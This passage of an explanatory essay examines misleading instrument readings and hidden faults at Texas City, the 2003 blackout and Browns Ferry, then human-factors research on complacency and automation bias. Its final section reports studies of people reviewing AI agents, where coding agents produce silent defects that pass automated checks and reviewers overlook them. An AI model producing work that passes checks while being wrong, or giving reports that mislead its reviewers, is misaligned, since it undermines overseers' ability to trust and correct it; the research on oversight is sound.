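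A level gauge also misled operators at BP's Texas City refinery, but there the power was on and they could have found the error from figures available in the control room. On 23 March 2005, operators were restarting a 170-foot tower that separated light and heavy liquids, and they overfilled it. Flammable liquid escaped from a vent stack and exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180.

The *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) from the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) compares the gauge's readings that morning with the actual level, which investigators calculated afterwards.

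| Time | Gauge reading | Level this implied | Actual level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early morning, after the first filling | 99% | 9 feet | 13 feet |
| 11:16 a.m. | 93% | 8.7 feet | 67 feet |
| 11:50 a.m. | 88% | 8.4 feet | 98 feet |
| 12:42 p.m. | 80% | 8 feet | 140 feet |
| 1:04 p.m. | 78% | 7.9 feet | 158 feet |

The gauge covered only a 5-foot span near the bottom of the tower. It used a displacer, a weight that hangs in the liquid. As the liquid rises around the weight, the upward force on the weight increases, and the instrument converts this force into a level. Once the weight is fully submerged, adding liquid no longer changes the force, which then depends only on the liquid's density. Density falls as the liquid heats up, so the reading went down as the operators heated the tower.

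The calibration was also wrong. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP*, the settings came from data sheets that had probably not changed since 1975. This may help explain why the reading never reached 100%, even with the displacer submerged. A reading stuck at 100% would have warned the operators that the level was above the gauge's range, but the gauge read 93%, which suggested that the liquid was still within it.

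The falling reading also matched what the board operator, who ran the unit from the control room, expected. In his experience, the level dropped when the tower warmed up. Operators usually started with more liquid than the 50% the procedure specified, because losing the flow from the bottom of the tower would shut down the furnace.

### The missing subtraction

At 10:10 a.m., the control system indicated that 20,000 barrels a day were entering the tower and 4,100 were leaving. There are 42 gallons in a barrel, so the tower was gaining

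(20,000 − 4,100) × 42 ÷ 24 ≈ 27,800 gallons an hour

The tower was 170 feet tall and could hold 154,800 gallons, or about 910 gallons per foot. On these figures, the level should have been rising by about 31 feet an hour. The gauge already read 97%, so the liquid should have passed the top of the gauge's range in less than a minute. Instead, the reading fell for the next three hours, which was inconsistent with the flows.

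In normal operation, about 40% of the feed left the top of the tower as vapour. Even with that loss, the tower would still have gained 7,900 barrels a day, or about 15 feet an hour.

The indicated outflow was also wrong. The board operator had closed the outlet valve, and the CSB concluded that there was probably no outflow. With 20,000 barrels a day entering and nothing leaving, the level would rise by about 38 feet an hour, from 13 feet at 9:51 to about 67 feet at 11:16, which matches the CSB's figure. The problem can be detected with this calculation even using the faulty flow meter's reading, because the meter's error was small compared with the difference between inflow and outflow.

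The board operator knew that the valve was shut, so he had reason to distrust the reading of 4,100. But he was running three process units, and the CSB found that the display did not make the imbalance between inflow and outflow clear. The two flows appeared on separate screens, and the system did not calculate the difference.

Comparing inflow with outflow also has limits. At about 1 p.m., the operator finally got liquid flowing out of the tower, and within minutes more was leaving than entering. But the level kept rising because the liquid expanded as it heated. The outflow added to the expansion, because the hot liquid leaving the tower passed through a heat exchanger that warmed the incoming feed. At 1:14 p.m., liquid spilled over the top of the tower.

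### Alarms and checks at Texas City

The tower had two high-level alarms. The first went off at 3:09 a.m. and stayed on until the explosion. Operators routinely filled the tower past that point, so the alarm did not signal anything unusual to them. The second alarm had a switch independent of the gauge and should have gone off at 7.9 feet, but it never did. The night crew did not notice that it had failed to sound, so nobody reported the fault.

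The tower also had a sight glass, a window in its side through which a worker could check the level. Residue had made it unreadable for several years. The board operator knew this and did not ask anyone to look.

Workers had reported before the start-up that the gauge needed repair, but supervisors postponed the repair until afterwards. The day before the explosion, technicians were testing the alarms when a supervisor told them there was no time for more checks. He then initialled the start-up procedure to record that the checks were complete. Another entry stated that all the control valves worked, although operators had seen that one did not move. These false entries hid the faults from anyone who relied on the paperwork.

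A second alarm that stayed silent misled the crew in the last few minutes. When the pressure jumped, the board operator noticed that the high-level alarm on the drum that collected escaping liquid had not gone off. The crew again blamed the pressure on trapped gas or a lack of liquid returning to the top of the tower, and kept trying to lower it. They cut the heat, but the feed continued until the explosion.

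The CSB recommended that BP fit its distillation towers with several level indicators and automatic controls to prevent overfilling, and that control screens clearly show the balance of material in and out. Other recommendations dealt with the consequences of a release. After the accident, an industry standard banned lightweight wooden trailers from hazardous areas, because everyone killed had been in or around trailers. A 2014 guide required safer alternatives to open vent stacks wherever a vapour cloud might explode.

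The CSB's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion* (2025) lists 25 of its 26 recommendations as successfully closed. The remaining one asks the federal workplace safety regulator to require a safety review before changes such as budget cuts and staff reductions. A closed recommendation means the CSB accepted the response, which is weaker evidence of improved safety than a fall in the number of overfilled towers would be. In its report on a later fire at the BP-Husky refinery in Toledo, Ohio, the CSB still cited the overflow of process vessels as an example of a recurring failure.

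### The 2003 blackout

Power grids have far more instruments than a refinery tower, so operators depend on software to alert them to the readings that matter. On 14 August 2003, a blackout left about 50 million people in the United States and Canada without power. A joint US-Canadian government task force traced its start to northern Ohio, where the company FirstEnergy ran the grid.

At 2:14 p.m., the alarm program in FirstEnergy's control room stopped working. Readings still reached the screens, but the program no longer warned the operators when a line switched off or a reading exceeded its limit. Nothing alerted the operators to the failure, so it looked the same to them as a period with no problems on the grid.

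The servers that ran the alarm program failed at 2:41 and 2:54, and an automatic message alerted the company's computer staff. They restarted the servers at 3:08, which appeared to fix the problem, but the alarm program was still stuck. The computer staff had not checked with the operators that the alarms were working again, and the operators did not know the alarms had ever stopped.

Between 3:05 and 3:41, three major power lines sagged into trees and switched off. Each loss pushed more current onto the remaining lines. Neighbouring companies phoned FirstEnergy about signs of trouble, but its operators gave more weight to the absence of alarms in their control room. They did not realise until about 3:42 that the alarm program had failed. The loss of another major line, just before 4:06, set off a cascade that lasted about seven minutes.

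The individual readings showed that the lines were out of service, and the operators could have checked them. But an alarm system exists to spare people that work, and the operators had no reason to do it while they trusted the system.

### The grid estimator

The Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO), which coordinated the grid across the region, was supposed to notice what FirstEnergy missed. It used a state estimator, which checks meter readings against a model of the network. Just after noon, a line in Indiana switched off, but the model still listed it as in service. The readings no longer matched the model, so the estimator could not produce a usable result.

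To look for the fault, an analyst switched off the setting that ran the estimator automatically every five minutes. He found the incorrect line status and corrected it by about 1 p.m., but forgot to switch the automatic setting back on before he went to lunch.

His colleagues discovered this at about 2:40 and restarted the automatic runs. But a line in Ohio had also switched off at 2:02, and the estimator failed again because the line's status did not feed into MISO's model automatically. The staff had to phone a neighbouring grid operator to find out about the line, and got a good solution at 3:41. The estimator was back in full automatic operation at 4:04, two minutes before the cascade.

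In both cases, the mismatch between readings and model correctly showed that something was wrong but not which record to correct, and staff spent most of an hour on each search. The estimator was therefore least useful while lines were switching off, when MISO most needed it. Grid operators can reduce this problem by feeding the status of neighbouring lines into the model automatically, though a faulty status signal would then reach the model just as quickly.

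In 2005, Congress made it possible to enforce the grid's reliability standards, which had been voluntary. A later standard, in force since 2018, addresses the silent alarm program by requiring grid operators to have a separate monitor that notifies control-room staff when the alarm system fails. Such a monitor would also have suited the server on the Cambrian line, where no alarm covered the thread that stopped.

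### Operator error

Official accounts of these accidents often blame the people at the controls. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *BP issues recommendations to prevent recurrence of fatal explosion*, BP's own investigation of Texas City attributed the overfilling to a failure to drain the tower and take effective emergency action. BP treated these as signs of a failure to follow established policies and procedures. At Three Mile Island, the operators are blamed mainly for turning down the emergency pumps. If they had left the pumps running, the stuck valve would have caused little damage.

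Derivan accepts that this action was wrong but argues that the operators had been trained to take it. On Babcock & Wilcox's simulator, they learned to respond to leaks in the water-filled parts of the system, where the level and the pressure fall together. A leak from the steam at the top of the pressuriser makes the pressure fall while the level rises, and neither the manufacturer's training nor its procedures covered this. Trainees who did not limit the emergency pumps as taught would fail their certification exam.

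He compares this to teaching people to drive on a simulator that models ice incorrectly. A driver who skids on a real icy road and steers as taught will crash, and investigators who look only at how the driver steered will find driver error.

His best evidence is that operators at two plants made the same decision. At Davis-Besse, five licensed operators either turned off the pumps or agreed with doing so. Eighteen months later, several more operators did the same at Three Mile Island. A mistake caused by one person's carelessness would be unlikely to recur like this. In a November 1977 memo, written after the Davis-Besse incident, a Babcock & Wilcox engineer called Walters agreed that the operators there had responded correctly, given their training. Although he worked for the reactor's manufacturer, he shared the operators' false assumption that level and pressure would move in the same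 direction.

Derivan also claims that the official investigators understood this but left it out, partly to avoid influencing a lawsuit between the plant's owner and the manufacturer. He presents this as his own inference and cites no document. He has a personal interest in the question because his crew made the same choice.

His argument explains why the operators turned down the pumps better than why they took more than two hours to close the block valve. They had a written procedure for a hot drain pipe, and the Davis-Besse crew, with the same kind of training, found a similar fault in about 20 minutes. But Three Mile Island's managers had let the plant run for weeks with the pipe above the temperature at which the procedure required action, so the operators had learned that the limit did not mean much.

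At Texas City, the procedure called for the outlet valve to be on automatic control, with the level set to 50%. The gauge stayed above 50% all morning, so the valve would have opened and drained liquid from the tower. Closing it was a serious departure from the procedure, but the board operator believed he had instructions not to send the heavy liquid to storage. The CSB found that most of the 19 start-ups in the previous five years had also departed from the written procedures, and managers who had tolerated this could not reasonably blame one man. If he had followed the procedure, the start-up would probably have gone well, and the next crew would have had the same faulty gauge, the same alarm that didn't sound, and paperwork showing that both had been checked.

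## Maintenance and test records: how long false indications last

The high-level alarm at Texas City gave no sign that it was broken, because a working alarm is also silent while the level is low. A fault like this lasts until a test reveals it or the equipment fails when someone needs it. How long a plant runs with such faults depends on how often it tests and on what its tests can detect.

### The average time with a hidden fault

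Suppose a valve develops hidden faults at a constant rate λ. Technicians test it at regular intervals of length T and repair any fault they find. If λT is small, the chance that a fault appears during one interval is about λT. The fault is equally likely to start at any point in the interval, so on average it lasts for half of it, T/2. The share of time that the valve spends with a hidden fault is therefore

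λT × (T/2) ÷ T = λT/2

With λ = 0.02 a year, or one fault every 50 years on average, a valve tested yearly is faulty 1% of the time. This is also the chance that it is faulty if an emergency comes at a random moment. The chance rises from zero just after a test to nearly 2% just before the next one.

Now suppose the yearly test can reveal only 80% of these faults, and the rest stay hidden until an overhaul after 20 years.

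| Type of fault | Faults per year | Time between checks that can reveal it | Average share of time with the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly test can reveal it | 0.016 | 1 year | 0.8% |
| Only the overhaul can reveal it | 0.004 | 20 years | 4.0% |
| Both | 0.02 | | 4.8% |

The one-fifth of faults that the yearly test misses accounts for five-sixths of the 4.8% total. Testing monthly would therefore reduce the total only to about 4.1%. A yearly test that revealed 95% of faults would reduce it to about 2%.

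The figure is this high because the yearly test misses the same faults every time. If it missed 20% of faults at random, the next test would probably find them. The average fault would then last nine months instead of six, and the valve would be faulty 1.5% of the time.

### A loose disc at Browns Ferry

Unit 1 of the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama has two pipe loops that can inject water into the reactor in an emergency or cool it after a shutdown. Each loop has a large valve that normally stays open. A motor raises the valve's stem, which lifts a disc off its seat and lets water through.

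On 23 October 2010, with the reactor shut down for refuelling, the operators tried to cool it with the second loop. The control-room lights showed that the valve was open and the pump was running, but there was no flow. The operators stopped the pump after 110 seconds and switched to the other loop, according to *Licensee Event Report 259/2010-003-02* (2012) by the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), which runs the plant. TVA found that the valve's disc had separated from the stem and wedged in its seat. The motor and stem still moved normally, so the lights changed as they would for a working valve.

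TVA traced the separation to undersized screw threads that had been in the valve since the plant's construction in the late 1960s. It concluded that the threads failed when the motor pulled the stem up while trapped water pressure held the disc down.

Nobody knows when this happened. The NRC's *Final Significance Determination of a Red Finding* (2011) and TVA's report give three possible starting points.

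| Possible start | Evidence | Time until discovery |
|---|---|---|
| June 2006 or later | The valve returned to service after refurbishment | Up to 4 years and 4 months |
| Before November 2008 | Motor test data showed no sign of the force needed to lift the disc | At least 23 months |
| After 13 March 2009 | The loop worked on that date | Up to 19 months |

The NRC used the March 2009 date for its notice of violation. The plant's licence allowed seven days with one loop out of service.

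TVA preferred the 2008 date. If that date is right, the flow of water must have lifted the loose disc out of the way in March 2009, when the loop still worked. TVA argued that the disc would also have come free within seven minutes in an emergency. The NRC was not convinced. It found the motor data ambiguous, because another valve with an intact disc had given similar results. TVA's longest estimate for freeing the disc came from a single test on a model, under conditions that differed significantly from those TVA had calculated for the plant. In the two known cases of a disc stuck in its seat at Browns Ferry, in 1974 and 2010, the disc had not come free while the system was running.

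The NRC rated the failure red, the most serious of its four levels, largely because the plant's plan for certain fires relied on this loop. TVA appealed, but the NRC upheld the rating, according to WBBJ's *Nuclear Plant Safety Concern Upheld*.

### Why the valve passed its tests

Every quarter, technicians opened and closed the valve while watching its lights. In a separate test, they checked its position by eye, but from outside they could see only the stem. The lights also depended on the stem, so a valve with a loose disc would pass both tests just as a sound one would. On a quarterly schedule, the valve would have passed the first test about six times between March 2009 and October 2010.

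With a quarterly test, a hidden fault should last about six weeks on average. But for a blocked valve, the relevant interval was the 19 months between uses of the loop for cooling. A fault that started at a random point in that period would have lasted almost ten months on average.

TVA told the NRC that checking the lights and the stem met the testing code and was normal practice in the industry. The NRC called this an improper interpretation. Under the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) code, other evidence, such as a flow meter reading, "should" supplement a look at the valve "where practicable". The NRC had once written in its guidance that such evidence "must" be used for valves whose stem could move without the disc, but it changed this to "should" in a later edition. The wording gave TVA some excuse, but TVA's own experience weakened it, because discs had separated from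 their stems in several valves at the plant, including the corresponding valve in unit 2 in 1974.

TVA had also excluded this valve from a more demanding test programme in 2004. It classed the valve as "passive" because the valve normally stood open, the position needed in an emergency. But operators sometimes closed it, and then it had to open again. TVA at first maintained that it could not reasonably have found the fault before the valve failed, but in its 2012 report it listed the wrong classification as a root cause of the failure to detect the fault. It then began adding the valve and the five others of the same type to the programme.

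### The rule on supplementing valve lights

American regulations now require plants to check valve indications by "supplementing valve position indicating lights with other indications, such as flow meters". The requirement is in section 50.55a(b)(3)(xi) of Title 10, as of July 2026, in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. It covers valves with remote position indicators at plants that use the 2012 or a later edition of the ASME code. Its stated purpose is to confirm the position of the *obturator*, the part of a valve that blocks the flow, such as the disc at Browns Ferry.

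When the NRC (2022) amended the rule, it explained that it found the ASME code's statement that the observations "need not be concurrent" confusing. If one person watches the lights on Monday and another measures the flow on Thursday, neither can tell whether the lights were right. The NRC therefore wants plants to monitor the lights and the flow at the same time, though the observers can be in different places. A plant may still test a valve's opening on one day and its closing on another.

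Flow is better evidence than an indicator light, but it may not reveal a loose disc. If TVA's 2008 date for the separation is right, the disc was already loose when water flowed through the Browns Ferry valve in March 2009. A flow test that day would have correctly shown that the loop could deliver water, but not that a single bad closure could leave the valve blocking it.

The basic interval for this check is two years, though motor-operated valves follow a separate schedule in the code. In 2022, the NRC accepted an interval of up to 12 years for valves whose stem and disc are not susceptible to separation. By the λT/2 formula, making the interval six times longer leaves the average risk unchanged only if the fault is six times rarer in these valves. The longer interval therefore depends on engineers correctly judging which valves are not susceptible.

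The rule may change again. The NRC's *Approval of the 2023 Edition of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers* (2026) proposes amendments to section 50.55a, mainly to adopt a newer edition of a different ASME code, the one for boilers and pressure vessels. The NRC plans to publish the final version on 5 November 2026, according to its *Rulemaking Activities Planned* (2026).

### Five pumps that were not ready

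*Events Involving Undetected Unavailability of the Turbine Driven AFW Train* (Trager, 1984), an NRC evaluation, describes five similar faults from 1982 and 1983. In each case, a steam-driven backup pump was out of service because a valve had cut off its steam. These pumps feed water to the steam generators if the main supply fails.

| Plant and date | Time out of service | Indication in the control room | How staff found the fault |
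|---|---|---|---|
| Sequoyah 2, January 1982 | Unknown | No indicator for this condition | Pump failed to start when needed |
| Salem 1, August 1983 | 8 days | Position switch out of adjustment | Pump failed to start when needed |
| Salem 2, October 1983 | 16 hours | Lamp correctly showed the fault | Operator noticed the lamp |
| San Onofre 3, October 1983 | 25 hours | Apparent intermittent instrument fault | Pump failed to start when needed |
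| Ginna, December 1983 | 12 hours | Light wrongly showed the valve as open | Operator saw the valve on a routine walk |

In three of the five cases, staff discovered the fault only because they needed the pump. Electrically driven pumps were available each time, so none of the failures caused serious harm.

Some of the times in the table measure something other than how long a fault went unnoticed. At Salem 2, the operator saw the lamp about an hour after the test that left the valve in the wrong position, and the rest of the 16 hours passed before staff declared the pump ready again. At San Onofre, 25 hours is the time since the pump's last successful test, so the fault may have lasted much less time.

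At Ginna, a single switch controlled both the valve's red "open" light and its green "closed" light, so neither light could be used to check the other. Someone had probably knocked the valve's trip lever by accident. Insulation debris then stopped the valve from moving far enough to operate the switch, so the red light stayed on.

Trager attributes the faults at Sequoyah and the two Salem units to staff not returning equipment to service properly. At both Salem units, this apparently happened after testing or maintenance. The λT/2 formula leaves out faults that testing causes. Suppose technicians leave a valve in the wrong position after one test in 200, and nobody notices until the next test. The valve is then out of service for an extra 0.5% of the time, no matter how often they test. A separate check soon after each test would remove most of this extra downtime. Sequoyah introduced a separate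 check, with a worker looking at the valve once per shift.

The five cases are not enough to calculate a failure rate, because Trager does not say how many such pumps were in use or for how long. The count also depends on what plants had to report. Trager found most of the cases through the event reports that plants file with the NRC, but the Ginna fault did not require one. It is on record because the plant notified the NRC and later sent a letter about it. Other short faults may be recorded only in the plants' own logs.

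### Faults missing from the records

Records contain only the faults that someone found, so they undercount those that no test looks for. Among 1,000 new valves with the same fault rate as before, about 20 develop a fault each year, and technicians find 16 of them with the yearly test that can reveal 80% of faults. An engineer who uses these records would estimate λ as 0.016 and calculate that a valve is faulty 0.8% of the time. The true average over 20 years is 4.8%, six times as high. After ten years, about 40 valves would have a hidden fault despite passing every test.

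The technicians have recorded every result accurately, so better record-keeping would not correct this. The faults missing from the records appear only when a valve fails in use or someone inspects it by a different method. The Washington Metro, for instance, did not test its network for parasitic oscillation until after the Fort Totten collision.

Dates in the records can also hide how long a fault lasted. In its report on Browns Ferry, the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) followed NRC guidance and gave the date of discovery, 23 October 2010, as the date of the event. The text of the report discusses the earlier dates, but a database that held only the event date would show the fault beginning on the day operators found it. The NRC's *Event Notification Report for June 04, 2025* (2025) shows a similar delay in a case of manufacturing faults associated with a broken stem in a different type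 of valve at Browns Ferry unit 3. TVA made its determination on 4 June 2025, more than a year after the manufacturer began its evaluation.

One way to estimate the number of hidden faults is to take apart a sample of equipment that has passed its tests. After the 2010 failure, TVA inspected the other five valves of the same type at Browns Ferry and found them all intact. This is weak evidence about the type, because even if one in five such valves had a loose disc, a random sample of five would contain no loose discs about a third of the time.

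## Experiments with human operators

Maintenance records can show how long a false indication lasted, but they rarely show why the people watching it didn't notice. Experimenters study why people miss such errors by creating a fault in a simulated plant or aircraft, where they know the actual state, and recording what people do. They distinguish *detection* (noticing that something is wrong) from *diagnosis* (working out what is wrong). The crew at Three Mile Island detected trouble within seconds but left the relief valve leaking for more than two hours.

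### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that designers automate the tasks they can and leave the rest to the operator, who then has to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

Bainbridge thought people were badly suited to monitoring. Earlier experiments had found that even motivated people can't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where very little happens. Plants often made operators keep a log to hold their attention, but she pointed out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Designers also install a computer because it makes some decisions better than the operator, yet the operator must then judge whether those decisions are right.

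Taking over from automation is hard too, because skills fade without practice and an operator who hasn't been controlling the process knows less about its current state. Bainbridge noted that process operators often came in 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing, but an operator who has to take over when automation fails may not have time for this.

She also warned that automatic control can hide a fault by compensating for it. Suppose customers draw 10 litres a minute from a tank, and a controller keeps the level constant by adjusting the inflow, which can reach 20 litres a minute. If a leak starts and slowly grows, the controller lets in more water to match. The level starts to fall only when the leak exceeds 10 litres a minute, and by then the inlet valve is fully open. The level gauge is correct the whole time, so to detect the leak before the level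 falls, the operator would have to notice the rising inflow.

Bainbridge based her argument on reasoning and other people's findings rather than an experiment of her own. Several later experiments tested parts of it.

### Complacency

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people use a flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. The participants steered and managed the fuel by hand, while an automatic routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The researchers measured how often participants caught malfunctions that the routine missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant, either high or low, for some participants and alternated between high and low every ten minutes for others.

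After about 20 minutes, participants whose automated routine had constant reliability were much worse at catching its failures than those whose routine varied in reliability. The researchers called this *complacency*. High reliability alone can't explain it, since the constant condition included a routine that was consistently poor. People probably check less once the automation has behaved the same way for a while. This doesn't justify making good automation worse from time to time, because the extra failures could easily outnumber the extra catches.

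When monitoring was the participants' only task, they caught the failures very efficiently, whether or not the routine's reliability varied. This counts against the idea that people can't monitor, at least in half-hour sessions with frequent failures. Competing work seems to matter more, and real operators usually have plenty of it. For example, the board operator at Texas City was running three process units.

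The word "complacency" also suggests a fault in the person, which these results don't establish. The psychologist Neville Moray later objected that people with several tasks have to divide their attention, so they will miss some failures even if they divide it well. To demonstrate complacency, an experimenter would have to show that people checked the automation less often than they should have.

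### Following a wrong aid

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, gave students a simulated flight task in which they had to respond to events shown on gauges. Half the students also had a computer aid that announced events and recommended actions. The aid was usually right but sometimes missed an event or recommended the wrong action. The gauges were always correct, and the students knew this.

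When the aid missed an event, students using it responded about 59% of the time, while those working without an aid responded about 97% of the time. When it recommended a wrong action, students followed it in roughly two-thirds of cases, even though the gauges contradicted it. Researchers call this tendency *automation bias*. Missing an event because the aid did not report it is an *error of omission*, and following wrong advice is an *error of commission*. The FirstEnergy operators made an error of omission in 2003, when their alarm program had stopped and they took the lack of alarms to mean that nothing was wrong.

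The aid could still have been worth having. Suppose people respond to every event the aid announces and miss 41% of the rest. If the aid announces more than about 93% of events, they would miss fewer overall than people without an aid, who miss 3% (0.07 × 41% ≈ 3%). This calculation leaves out the harm from wrong advice, which might be much greater if the advice is to shut down a working engine.

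The way an aid gives its advice may also matter. In an experiment in *Fault management in supervisory control*, 30 maritime students diagnosed disturbances with one of two support tools. One tool required them to enter the values of the symptoms, and the other gave them the correct action directly. The advice was the same, but the students who were given the action directly took more incorrect actions. Reading the instruments probably made the other students think about the fault, but it also takes time that an operator may not have in an emergency.

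### Losing track of the situation

Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, studied what happens when people have to take over from an automated system. Participants made navigation decisions for car journeys with the help of an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to give advice. The system's role ranged from making suggestions to making the decisions itself, and participants in a comparison condition worked without it. The system then failed, and the participants who had used it had to decide for themselves.

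Participants who had relied on more automation took longer to decide after the failure. They had taken in the basic facts about as well as people working by hand, but they understood the situation less well. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the main cause was the shift from active to passive processing, since everyone could see the information on the screen. Keeping people involved in the decisions reduced the problem.

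This result supports Bainbridge's claim that operators who only watch a process know less about its state. It doesn't test her claim about fading skills, since the experiment was too short for skills to fade. The harm it measured was a delay in choosing a route, which is weak evidence that operators would misread a reactor.

### Displays that show physical relations

These experiments concern people's attention, but even an attentive operator can misread a plant if the display shows the wrong things. At Texas City, the inflow and outflow appeared on separate screens, and nobody calculated the difference.

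Vicente and Rasmussen argued that the properties operators care about in complex plants often can't be observed directly, so a display with one indicator for each sensor isn't enough. Their alternative, *ecological interface design*, calculates the physical relations between readings and shows them graphically. An ecological display for the Texas City tower might have shown inflow, outflow and the change in the tower's contents in one graphic. A fault that makes the readings inconsistent with a physical law, such as the conservation of mass, is then visible even if nobody foresaw it.

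But the display has to calculate these relations from sensors. Suppose a dairy heats 2 kg of milk a second from 60°C to 72°C to pasteurise it. Heating a kilogram of milk by one degree takes about 3.9 kilojoules, so the milk gains

2 × 3.9 × 12 ≈ 94 kilowatts

An ecological display might show this next to the heat that the heater supplies, and the two match when the plant is working properly. If a pipe between the plant's inlet and the heater starts to leak 0.2 kg of milk a second and the heater's output stays the same, the remaining 1.8 kg a second warms by 13.3 degrees instead of 12. What the operator sees depends on where the flow meters are.

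| | Flow meters at the inlet and the heater | Flow meter at the inlet only |
|---|---|---|
| Flow that the display uses for the heater | 1.8 kg a second | 2 kg a second |
| Heat supplied | 94 kW | 94 kW |
| Heat gained, as displayed | 94 kW | 104 kW |
| Mismatch on the display | Between the two flow meters, where the leak is | At the heater, which is working |

With both meters, the operator can use the display to find the leak. With only one, the display correctly shows that something is wrong but points to the heater, because the software is programmed to treat all the milk entering the plant as reaching the heater. A plain diagram with the same sensors would show only the flow, the temperatures and the heater's output. The operator might take longer to notice the problem but would have less reason to blame the heater.

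### The instrumentation experiment

In *Minimal Instrumentation May Compromise Failure Diagnosis With an Ecological Interface*, Reising and Sanderson (2004) had participants diagnose failures in a simulated pasteurising plant. Participants used either an ecological display or a conventional piping-and-instrumentation diagram, which shows the plant's pipes and equipment with the readings beside them. The researchers also varied the instrumentation, which was either maximally adequate, with sensors supplying all the data the display needed, or minimally adequate.

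Participants diagnosed failures best with the ecological display and full instrumentation. With minimal instrumentation, their performance dropped much more on the ecological display than on the diagram. It ended up slightly worse on the ecological display, though that difference wasn't statistically significant. The ecological display's advantage therefore depended on the sensors behind it, and a plant that replaces its screens but keeps its old instruments may get little benefit.

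Reising's 1999 dissertation, *The Impact of Instrumentation Location and Reliability on the Performance of Operators*, helps to explain the drop. It also used a pasteurising simulation, and found that an ecological display helped diagnosis when dedicated sensors supplied the data for each relation. When the software derived the relations from distant sensors, participants still detected faults and reasoned about them better than with a conventional display, but their diagnoses were less accurate. The milk example is similar, since the operator sees a problem but looks in the wrong place. Averaged over all conditions, neither display was better for diagnosis or control. The two studies share an author and a type of plant, so they support each other less strongly than independent experiments would.

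St-Cyr, Jamieson and Vicente (2013), in *Ecological interface design and sensor noise*, gradually added noise to some of the sensors in a simulated heating process. At every level of noise, participants with the ecological display reached their targets faster and kept the process steadier than those without it. This is compatible with the earlier finding, because the experiment measured control rather than diagnosis, and Reising had also found that sensor failures didn't harm steady control with either display. Noise is also a milder problem than a missing sensor. Random errors partly cancel out over several readings, while the missing flow meter in the dairy makes the calculated heat wrong in the same direction every time.

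The remedy is to plan sensors and displays together. *Work Domain Analysis of a Pasteurization Plant* uses a model of the plant's purposes, physical laws and equipment to work out how an unreliable sensor affects what the operator can understand. Engineers could use this analysis to decide which extra meter is worth buying. They could also mark any displayed quantity that the software has inferred rather than measured.

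A backup instrument helps only if operators use it. Youmans and Ohlsson (2005), in *Training Produces Suboptimal Adaptation to Redundant Instrument Failure*, used a simulated control panel to study why operators neglect a backup when their usual instrument breaks. They found that training could make people adapt less well to the failure. Operators may therefore need to practise with the main instrument switched off, because practising while it works strengthens the habit of looking at it.

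### From the laboratory to the control room

Most of these experiments used short sessions and far more faults than a control room would see. Experimenters have little choice, because a control room with one serious false indication every ten years would take 1,200 years to produce 120 of them. An experiment in which 30 participants each face four failures in two hours gives researchers the same number of chances to see whether someone notices.

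Participants who see several failures an hour learn to expect them, so the experiments probably underestimate how often people miss a rare one. Other differences raise the estimate, because students know less about the equipment than professionals do, usually work alone, and face no consequences for missing a fault.

Professional experience doesn't remove automation bias. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) tested airline pilots in a simulator and gave them a false engine-fire message that the other instruments didn't support. Every pilot who received the message shut down the engine, and many later remembered other signs of fire that had never appeared. These false memories are also a problem for accident investigators, who often have to rely on what operators remember seeing.

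Real faults may also be harder to recognise than simulated ones. Klein, Pliske and colleagues reviewed incidents from a variety of real settings in *Problem detection* (2004). The incidents didn't fit an earlier theory that people notice a problem when enough discrepancies have built up, partly because the cues were subtle and depended on context. The hot drain pipe at Three Mile Island was such a cue.

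*Designing for Adaptation* points out that interactive simulations with injected faults make results easier to apply to real operations but harder to explain. When a pump fails, one participant may have a nearly full tank and another a nearly empty one, because they have been running the plant differently. If the first copes better, the reason may be the fuller tank rather than the display.

The experiments are therefore more useful for comparing conditions than for predicting error rates. Competing tasks and missing sensors will probably also cause trouble in a real control room, but we cannot assume that real operators will miss 41% of the events that their alarm system misses.

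### People who review AI agents

Few experiments have tested whether people notice errors in an AI agent's work or reports, and those published so far are small. A person reviewing an agent's work has one advantage over a plant operator, because the actual state is often a file or database entry that anyone with access can open, but the reviewer still has to decide that it is worth opening.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test in *Looks Fine to Me*. They first interviewed 12 people who regularly used AI about times when they had accepted its output without checking it carefully. Some had done so deliberately, because the task didn't matter much or the system had been doing well. Others realised only afterwards, such as one who found that an AI had cited an article that didn't exist.

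The researchers then asked 36 people to complete Python programming tasks with a coding agent. Each participant worked under three conditions, in which the agent produced correct code, code with a defect that caused the automatic checks to fail, or code with a "silent" defect that passed them. Participants readily identified faulty code when the checks failed, but often missed the silent defects while remaining highly confident. This suggests that they treated a passed check as evidence about faults the check couldn't reveal, much as technicians at Browns Ferry relied on valve lights that couldn't show a loose disc.

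Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants missed silent defects in several ways. Suppose an agent writes code that calculates refunds correctly for whole orders but not for parts of orders. One reviewer might only check that the program runs. Another might test it only with whole orders, which would not reveal the defect. A third might test part of an order, see the wrong amount, and assume the shop had deducted a fee. More time would help the first two only if they used it to test part of an order, and the third would already have the evidence.

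A clearer view of what an agent did may help reviewers find errors, but it may also make them trust the agent more when it is wrong. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new interface for reviewing the traces of agents that operate a computer, where a trace is the information the system provides about the agent's progress. Participants found errors faster with the new interface, by 0.65 standard deviations. But when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent had been right, by 0.85 standard deviations. Both figures are very uncertain because the study had only 12 participants.

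*Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) describes a study of how people diagnose failures, rather than how they detect them. Six participants from Microsoft, all experienced with language models, used a debugging tool to summarise the errors in two failed agent runs. Eight other people then received a list of those errors and tried to steer the agents to the right answer. The study can show whether the tool helps someone who is already looking for a fault, but a user who has just read "refund complete" has no reason to look for one.

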